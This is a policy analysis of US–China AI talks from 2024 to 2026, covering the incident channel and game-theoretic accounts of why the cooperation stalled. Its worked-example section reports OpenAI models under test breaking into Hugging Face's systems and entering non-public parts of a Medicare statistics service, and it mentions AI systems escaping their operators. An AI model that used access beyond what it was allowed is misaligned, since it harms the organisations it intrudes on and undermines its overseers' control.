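American and Chinese experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese team. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. No second round appears to have taken place before Biden left office in January 2025.

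The leaders themselves achieved more when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts with helping to make the agreement possible.

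The Lima agreement covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that inform it, so a president could still order a strike because an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for a missile. It was also easy to accept, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and neither can inspect the other's command systems. Even so, it appears to be the only limit on a use of AI that both governments have confirmed in writing.

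### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and neither government's main account of the visit mentions AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and market access for American beef. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) lists eight areas in which the countries would hold more exchanges, from military relations to tourism.

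The news about AI came from officials' remarks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was the first to speak about a dialogue. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). In the English version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the leaders agreed only to "hold dialogue", which is weaker because it could mean a single conversation.

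Specialists disagreed about the value of the meeting. Fudan University (2026) wrote that it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Officials held their next known talks on AI four months after the meeting.

### Washington, September 2026

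Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026), and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks in Geneva in 2024.

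In public, Trump sounded much less interested. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, appearing with Trump at the White House, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

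Both governments published accounts at the end of the visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same dialogue and channel as the seventh of eight results.

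The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly in wording. In the American account, the countries had already "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November", while in the Chinese account they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported from the White House fact sheet that both sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's text uses "AI" throughout.

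ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to keep the relationship stable. At least for AI, September was the high point of the year, because both governments put the same two promises in writing and named a month for one of them.

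### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that, according to Trump, they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

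A guardrail could be anything from a ban on certain experiments to a promise to keep talking. Trump had also rejected global regulation of AI at the summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That does not rule out an arrangement between two countries, but it suggests that he had nothing very demanding in mind.

The word "guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. According to that report, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not attribute this position to both sides. The agreement it attributes to them is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which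 may or may not cover AI. The Chinese-language report also says that Trump called for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his own term, which Xinhua uses only when reporting what he said.

A day after the meeting, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC about a further agreement, on military AI. He gave three versions of it in the interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

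- humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes
- the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The difference could matter for a warship's defences, which may shoot down an incoming missile automatically because a sailor would be too slow. An AI system that did this would break the agreement under the first version, but might not under the other two, depending on what counts as major. A person who approves a hundred targets an hour is technically involved in every decision, and none of the versions specifies how much involvement is enough.

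Voice of America (November 2026) found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent may well be right that Xi agreed, because China had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in Lima and Chinese officials have called for human control since 2023. But without a text to hold it to, either government can later say that it understood something different.

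| Outcome | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions, November 2024 | Written account | Written account |
| A government dialogue on AI, May 2026 | Bessent's remarks | Spokesman's remarks at a briefing |
| SI Dialogue, with an exchange by or in November, September 2026 | Written account | Written account |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Written account | Written account |
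| "Guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks | None |
| AI always under human control, November 2026 | None as a joint commitment | Written account, as Xi's view |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's television interview | None |

### What is known about the SI Dialogue

Neither government has named a head for the dialogue. In practice, Bessent and He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, have led it. In 2024, diplomats and national security officials conducted the talks. A treasury secretary with direct access to the president can get a decision quickly, but he also has to settle tariffs, soybeans and rare earths with the same counterpart, so either side could easily trade a concession on AI for something else. No technical body, such as the American testing institute CAISI, has a publicly known role.

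Bessent gave the best description of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China was absent from the second day at Bletchley, which was about testing before release, so sharing practice on it now would be an advance if China wants it too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary does not list these topics.

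It is also unclear whether the dialogue exists yet. The White House had described it as established in September, but in the November speech Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). By 17 November the governments had announced no date for the exchange due that month, and by early December neither appears to have announced that it had taken place.

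Officials could argue that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was the exchange promised in the September texts. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and planned to travel there with Trump, and He Lifeng sat in on the talks. This would probably satisfy the wording, since the texts promised only an "exchange". It would have little substance, though, because there is no sign that anyone compared methods of testing models.

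### What is known about the incident channel

Bessent describes the channel as a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. That is most of what the public knows. Four things remain undefined:

- **Staff.** Neither government has said which office would send or receive an alert, or whether somebody would be there at night.
- **Threshold.** Neither has said what makes an incident serious. Berkowitz raised this question in September, and it was still open in mid-November.
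- **Content.** An alert could be one sentence or a technical file.
- **Response.** The receiving government has no stated duty to reply, to help or to keep the information secret.

The two governments may have settled some of this in private, and they might have good reasons to keep a threshold confidential. But companies also need to know the threshold, because a government can pass on only the information it receives.

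### A worked example: the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, before the channel existed, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but that the models' safeguards had blocked the attempt. According to Roytburg, the team then used an open Chinese model.

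If the channel had been working, the US government would have notified China, since by Bessent's description the government whose models are involved sends the alert. But OpenAI or Hugging Face would first have had to tell the US government. OpenAI had no written policy that required this, and any report it owed under California law would have gone to the state government.

American officials would then have had to decide whether the breach was serious enough to report. One private company's models had broken into another, with no known harm to anyone in China. The notification mechanism that the United States proposed in New York was for incidents affecting national security, and on a narrow reading the breach would not have qualified. A Chinese official could disagree, since Chinese developers distribute their models through Hugging Face and would want to know whether an intruder had tampered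 with the files.

Timing would also have been a problem. An AI agent can break into a network within hours, so an alert sent only after a report under California's 15-day limit, or even New York's 72-hour limit, would arrive too late to help anyone prepare. A useful warning would have to go out on the first day, when OpenAI might not yet know what its models had done or whether it had stopped all of them.

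The hardest question is what Washington would have had to reveal. In a minimal alert, officials could have said that the models were American, that no government had ordered the intrusion, when it began, whether it had stopped, and what traces to look for. To make the warning more useful, they would have had to explain how the models got in. That might have exposed an unpatched flaw, and a rival would have learned how capable an unreleased American model was. OpenAI would probably have objected to sharing those details too.

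China would have had less to disclose, but it too would have faced risks. If it confirmed finding the same traces in its own networks, it would reveal something about how it monitors them. If it did not answer, the Americans would not know whether the incident was over.

The case for a channel is strongest in a hypothetical where the same models break into a Chinese bank. The bank's security staff would see a skilled attack coming from American computers and might reasonably take it for an American intelligence operation. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack because the countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. An early message from Washington could prevent that mistake, but only if Beijing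 believed it, since an attacker would also say it was an accident. Chinese alerts could also be misread. Bessent has said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and American officials who hold that view might treat an alert from Beijing as a confession.

An incident channel between the United States and China also does little for anyone else. OpenAI disclosed that, during internal training and testing in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. The channel would not have warned the people most affected, because they were in Australia.

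### Lessons from older hotlines

Many commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. Before then, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegram, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the courier would not stop on the way. Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The "red telephone", as it was nicknamed, carried typed messages, which leave less room for misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters.

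The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was not enough by itself, so in 1971 the two countries added an agreement on nuclear accidents, promising to tell each other about certain incidents and to warn of some missile launches. Ruhl proposed a similar agreement for AI, under which each country would also notify the other of major training runs and new military systems that use AI. The incident channel, like the hotline in 1963, provides a means of communication but has no agreed list of what to communicate.

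The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. The two governments owned their nuclear weapons and generally knew where they were and when one had gone missing. Private companies own most frontier models, and some Chinese models are open-weight, so Beijing may not know who is running them. It can also take weeks to establish that an AI agent was behind an intrusion, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

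China and the United States opened a direct communications link between their capitals in 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries in 2008. The military link reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, is said to have assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. Its defence ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for talking.

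That explanation is a bad sign for an AI channel. American officials see a hotline as a tool for when relations are at their worst, but China's government has sometimes treated contact as a favour it can withdraw. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen and told Trump to handle the issue correctly if he wanted to avoid a serious setback in relations.

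An incident between private companies might be easier to discuss than a confrontation between armed forces, because neither government would lose face by admitting that a company's test had gone wrong. Officials would also do better to use the channel often for minor things, such as a monthly test message, so that answering becomes routine. According to China's September account, the two militaries separately plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could help with AI too, because the armed forces, not the treasury, would presumably handle an autonomous drone that strays across a border.

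### New chip limits three days before the summit

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits extend to data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had given Chinese developers that could not buy the best chips a possible way to train models on them. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, and Bessent said there had been few orders.

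Roytburg reported that looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, so after two months of talks on AI he had got the opposite of what he wanted. A Chinese official could fairly ask why Beijing should discuss the risks of its models with a government that is trying to stop China from building them. Bessent answered that competition and the agreement on military AI are unrelated. He also argued that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models.

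The timing can also support a more hopeful conclusion. China did not cancel the meeting or publicly tie AI safety to chips, and it described the talks as positive and constructive. In Geneva in 2024, it had complained prominently about American restrictions. China may simply have cared more about tariffs, or have become less dependent on American chips. But the episode shows that the two governments can talk about AI risk during a dispute over chips, at least when the talks require neither to give anything up.

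### A replacement for the summits, or talks about talks?

Some people see these meetings as the successor to the summits that began at Bletchley. The two governments with authority over most frontier developers now discuss AI at the highest level, more often than ever. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that no American and Chinese leaders had met so many times in one year. The two governments have also returned to severe risks, which governments had dropped from the summit texts by the New Delhi meeting. No summit created a direct line between Washington and Beijing for incidents.

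So far, these could be described as talks about talks. In May the leaders agreed to hold a dialogue, in September they agreed to hold it by November, and in November Bessent said it was still being set up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the same article expected modest steps at most.

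The sceptics have the stronger case on results so far. Bletchley and Seoul produced a scientific report, published company frameworks and a network of institutes, whereas the bilateral talks have yet to produce anything outsiders can inspect. The talks also don't give other countries what they got from the summits. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, describes the worry that the two powers will make a deal without consulting anyone else, and Australia's experience with its Medicare statistics suggests why such a deal on AI would be a concern.

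The talks are slow but still worth taking seriously. The incident channel is a more concrete idea than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations, and the two governments could set it up without agreeing on chips, Taiwan or what "control" means. According to a summary in EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder progress.

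Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle. They could put the channel into operation there with two short announcements, one naming the office in each country that will answer and the other listing the kinds of incident that each country will report.

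## Why cooperation stalled: the explanations compared

Cooperation on frontier models has taken seven forms since 2023, from summit promises to direct talks between the United States and China. The table compares them on participation, specificity, delivery and verification.

| Form of cooperation | US and China both in? | Most specific promise | Delivered? | Can outsiders check? | Since February 2025 |
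|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises at Bletchley and Seoul | At Bletchley only | Threshold proposals and company frameworks before the Paris summit | No thresholds; 12 of 20 frameworks | Documents yes, conduct no | Thresholds stopped; some company pledges became law |
| Summits in Paris and New Delhi | In New Delhi only | None on severe risk | Nothing to deliver | Nothing to check | Thinned, while endorsers grew |
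| Network of government institutes | US only | Joint tests and shared methods | Three tests, then guidance | Mostly, since methods are public | No joint test after July 2025; guidance on methods grew |
| Scientific reports and UN talks | Scientists from both; US government at working level | Regular reports | Yes | Yes | Grew |
| US-led coalitions | US only, though China accepted the G20 principles | Safer supply chains | Many members, little traceable money | Hardly | Grew, mostly outside model safety |
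| China's WAICO | China only | Help with building capacity | Not fully operational | Not yet | Grew, mostly outside model safety |
| Direct US–China talks | Both | An exchange by November 2026 and an incident channel | Nothing announced by early December | No | Restarted in May 2026 |

None of the seven has produced an obligation on frontier models that both governments accept and can check. Governments cooperated most successfully when they only had to share information or sign a document, and least successfully when a commitment might have limited what a company could build. A good explanation has to account for this pattern as well as the timing.

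### The change of government in Washington

The most obvious explanation is that Trump returned to office in January 2025. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an administration that rolled back American work on AI governance and attacked others who wanted to coordinate their own. If this were the main cause, cooperation should have been healthy until January 2025 and weak everywhere afterwards.

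But cooperation was already faltering before Biden left office. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and never held a second round under Biden. China did not join the Seoul texts. Most of the developers that had reportedly agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing were slow to do so. Ministers wanted proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit, which was almost nine months away. None had been published when Biden left office eight months later, so the new administration can hardly have caused the delay in the three weeks that remained.

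Emmie Hine, a researcher on AI ethics, sees more continuity between Biden's and Trump's AI policies than people often assume. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, she points out that Biden also built his AI policy around countering China, especially through export controls. Trump dropped the language of equity but continued to compete with China.

The change of US government explains a gap in the talks with China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons "a breaking of the seal". He told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem particularly interested (reposted as *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sixteen months passed before Trump and Xi agreed to new talks. Sullivan has an interest in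 this account, but the dates support it.

Trump's return is a weaker explanation for what happened next. His administration stayed in the Network, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and reopened the talks with China. Even Perry World House notes that the government institutes narrowed their work to cybersecurity and alignment, where officials recognise that catastrophic harm is possible. The cuts therefore fell mainly on bias, privacy and misinformation. Trump's return changed where the United States would cooperate and ruled out a global body, but it can't be the reason the thresholds never appeared.

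### A wider agenda at the summits

RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* puts more of the blame on the hosts. France presented its summit as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences and did not use it to follow up with the companies on their Seoul promises. On this view, the agenda grew until it no longer included frontier risk.

The summit texts fit this explanation well, since the passages on severe risk shrank in Paris and were absent from the New Delhi draft. The thresholds fit less well, because ministers were supposed to have proposals ready before the Paris meeting opened. They may have known from the French plans that nobody would ask for the proposals, which would have given them a good reason to stop working on them. At the least, the new agenda meant they did not have to explain a missed deadline in public.

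Smaller groups have so far done no better on frontier models, which suggests that a crowded agenda was not the main obstacle. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) expected little progress on international governance from the New Delhi summit, which Indian officials estimated a quarter of a million people would attend, and considered smaller and regional gatherings a better prospect. But neither Pax Silica, which began with seven like-minded governments, nor the G7, a group of rich countries, has set a limit on a dangerous capability. The talks between Washington and Beijing, which involve only two governments, haven't set one either.

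Developing countries deserve even less blame than the hosts do. At the UN, they asked for access and training, but France had dropped the thresholds a year before India held its summit. The United States then left severe risk out of the G20 principles, though it could have kept it in.

### Promises nobody had to keep

In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (2026), Shreya Tewari and Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative list a more practical problem, "a persistent gap between stated principles and operational reality", among the things that complicate AI safety, along with competing definitions and geopolitical tensions. If poor drafting and a lack of monitoring cause the gap, promises with a date and a responsible author should survive better than those without.

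A named author and a date help commitments get carried out, up to a point. The company frameworks and the UN panel's report had both, and the report and most of the frameworks appeared. The ministers' thresholds had a date but no drafter, and they never appeared. The US–China exchange due in November 2026 had a date and two obvious organisers, but whether it took place is still unclear. A named author seems to help more than a date, and neither seems to be enough when the organisers are rivals.

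Monitoring alone has not achieved much, since public lists of the companies without frameworks have led almost none of them to adopt one. Monitoring makes a broken promise harder to hide, but this only helps if someone cares that the promise was broken.

The vague-wording explanation also has a problem with cause and effect, because governments seem to have written vaguely about frontier models to avoid being bound. Diplomats can write precisely, and they did so in Lima, where neither side had to give anything up. The vague wording then made failure politically easier, since no minister had to admit to breaking a promise.

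### Commercial stakes

Kulacki (2025) writes in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that the leaders of the American AI industry "don't want to be governed", and that Trump won their money and support by promising them free rein. Kulacki works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. If he is right, companies will resist shared rules and governments will give way.

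The difference in resources makes this plausible. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, and the EU set aside about €1 billion to enforce and implement the AI Act. Pressure also predates Trump's second term. At about the time of the Bletchley summit, France and Germany, citing competitiveness, secured weaker requirements for foundation models in the Act.

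Industry pressure on the US government has continued since. In early May 2026, after talk of government reviews provoked a backlash in Silicon Valley, the White House sent its industry allies a memo assuring them that such reviews would be voluntary. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that the administration also considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but exempted them from its framework after American technology companies objected.

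Yet some of the companies with the most to lose from shared rules have asked for them. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. On 23 September, the chief executives of both companies asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to start with a measure every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

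Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected global control of AI. The government was refusing what the companies were asking for, the reverse of what Kulacki's account predicts. A cynic could answer that heavy testing requirements suit rich companies, and Roytburg makes a similar point. Companies may also find it easy to support a pause that needs China's agreement. But companies clearly do not all want the same thing. Commercial interests help to explain why the rules were weak, and probably mattered most between 2023 and 2025. By late 2026 they could no longer explain the US position on their own.

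### Rivalry and the incentive to race

Wilkinson and colleagues put rivalry first among the barriers to cooperation. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the related argument that if governments treat every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when they need it most.

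The 2024 Geneva talks went roughly that way. Four participants told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese team dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

A simple game shows how two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Each government chooses to restrain its frontier developers or to let them race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country, with the United States first and China second.

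| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If American officials expect China to restrain its developers, racing gives the United States a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If they expect China to race, racing gives the United States 1 instead of 0. They should therefore race whatever China does, and Chinese officials can reason the same way. Both countries then race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint.

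The racing argument rests on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone cooperated (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025). Bessent made the argument plainly on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a formula. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. If the coefficient is 1, two countries that advance by the same amount are no more secure than before. A country that slows down for safety falls behind immediately, while the accident it was trying to prevent lies in the future, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum.

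### How much detection would be enough

Now suppose the two governments have agreed to restrain their developers and each has some chance, *p*, of catching the other if it cheats. A government that catches a cheat starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. The cheat therefore gets 1 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise:

4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3. Cheating is worth 4 − 3*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of detection, so keeping the agreement is the better choice when *p* is above one third. For example, cheating is worth 3.4 if the chance of detection is 20%, but 2.5 if it is 50%.

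The required chance of detection, one third in this example, depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value is 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection has to reach seven ninths, or about 78%. The more the two governments believe that the first to build a superhuman system will dominate the other, the better their checks have to be. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, described the prevailing logic among American policymakers as that of "a winner-takes-all race".

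The calculation also assumes that a cheat loses its whole advantage as soon as the other side finds out. If the cheat keeps part of its head start after detection and gets 2 instead of 1, the necessary chance of detection rises to one half. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning through such a head start. It concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a cheat would find it harder to build a large lead.

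Being able to detect whether a rival is racing isn't enough to start cooperation, because a government that expects its rival to race from the first day still does better by racing too.

### If accidents would hurt the winner too

In the first version of the game, a government that races alone wins safely. But a system that escapes its operators in California could damage California first. Suppose accidents that also harm the racer reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A government that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because mutual restraint gives it 3, so mutual restraint is stable even without detection.

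Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a government that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Each government's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a government believes there is at least an even chance that its rival will restrain too.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis described some arms races as a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag together but each may leave to chase a hare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is also a stag hunt, and that advocates of racing have wrongly assumed it is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is great enough, imperfect verification could be sufficient, because it would mainly need to create some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other keep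 its word.

### What the game leaves out

The numbers are invented, so the one-third figure is only an illustration. The game also treats each country as a single player, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete with one another as well as with China. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competitive pressure can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would. An American president who wanted restraint would also have to solve this problem among companies at home.

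The United States and China may have different goals for AI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Chan says that the word "race" is an oversimplification and that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that China takes AI very seriously but cares more about using it in factories and hospitals than about being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. If he is right, American companies are mostly racing each other. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Chan's view. He thinks that China is behind because it lacks computing power and that its developers would like to catch up.

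Alvin Wang Graylin disputes Bessent's premise that China would keep going if America slowed down. Interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. Nobody has tested the premise, because neither government has seriously offered to slow down.

Real governments can also restrain themselves a little, watch what happens, and meet again in six months. Unlike players in the game, they can mistake compliance for cheating, and such a false alarm between Washington and Beijing could restart a race that neither had chosen.

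### How serious are the risks?

Most importantly, the game leaves out the players' disagreement about the payoffs. Whether the lone racer gets 4 or 2 is a judgement about how likely a disaster is and whom it would hurt. Two governments can look at the same models, judge this differently, and so believe they are playing different games.

Sullivan thinks that in 2024 China's leaders accepted in principle that AI required cooperation, but found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract" and felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, adds that the American side brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. If disagreement about risk was the obstacle, talks should resume once both sides are worried,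 even if they remain rivals.

That is close to what happened in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model found serious security flaws that experts had missed for decades. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that shared alarm over Mythos prompted the quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* says the subject returned to the two countries' public agenda on 7 May, when a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about possible talks. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. The US and Chinese governments negotiated the incident channel in September.

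The rivalry between the United States and China had not eased. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, and in November it tightened the limits on chips. If tension determined whether the two governments talked, they would have been unlikely to talk in 2026.

Rivalry even gave Washington and Beijing reasons to meet. In a June speech, quoted in an article republished by Senator Banks's office (2026), Bessent said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks would show Washington China's advances and weaknesses. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing has a motive too, because the Communist Party probably fears a rushed American model more than a Chinese one and would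 want to know what Washington plans to do about it. This is informed guesswork, but it fits the emphasis on control in Xi's July speech.

The choice of subject also helped. In Beijing, the American side wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", in the words of Reuters reporter Lawder. Neither government benefits when a criminal gang breaks into banks, so neither has anything to gain from racing alone or much reason to cheat.

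American and Chinese views have converged only partly. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) reports that Trump compared worries about AI safety to climate change and other "hoaxes" in the same speech in which he rejected global control. It also cites press reports that the incident channel might be little more than phone calls between Bessent and his Chinese counterpart. China's state broadcaster, in a post widely read as setting out conditions for the September talks, called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition" and for the United States to investigate its own companies first.

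Wilkinson and colleagues offer a broader version of this explanation, in which trust in science and the media has declined so far that governments can no longer agree on basic facts. The UN's scientific panel is good evidence against this, at least among experts, because its members from rival powers broadly agreed on a report. Governments had the facts they needed to discuss thresholds, but they did not agree on how much it was worth giving up.

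### How the causes combine

Together, rivalry and disagreement about risk best explain why cooperation stalled. Rivalry puts any country that holds back alone at a disadvantage, which is why promises that would have limited developers failed while reports and testing guidance survived. How dangerous governments think AI is determines whether they think that disadvantage is worth accepting. When both rival governments became more worried in 2026, they began to talk, but neither was worried enough, or trusted the other enough, to accept a limit.

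The other four explanations account for when and where the stall became visible, but none of them would have stopped two governments that badly wanted a common limit from agreeing on one. Trump's return interrupted the talks with China and closed off a global route. The French and Indian hosts removed the meeting at which somebody might have asked about the thresholds, and loose wording meant that nobody was embarrassed. Commercial pressure weakened the rules in Europe early on and has helped keep the American ones voluntary.

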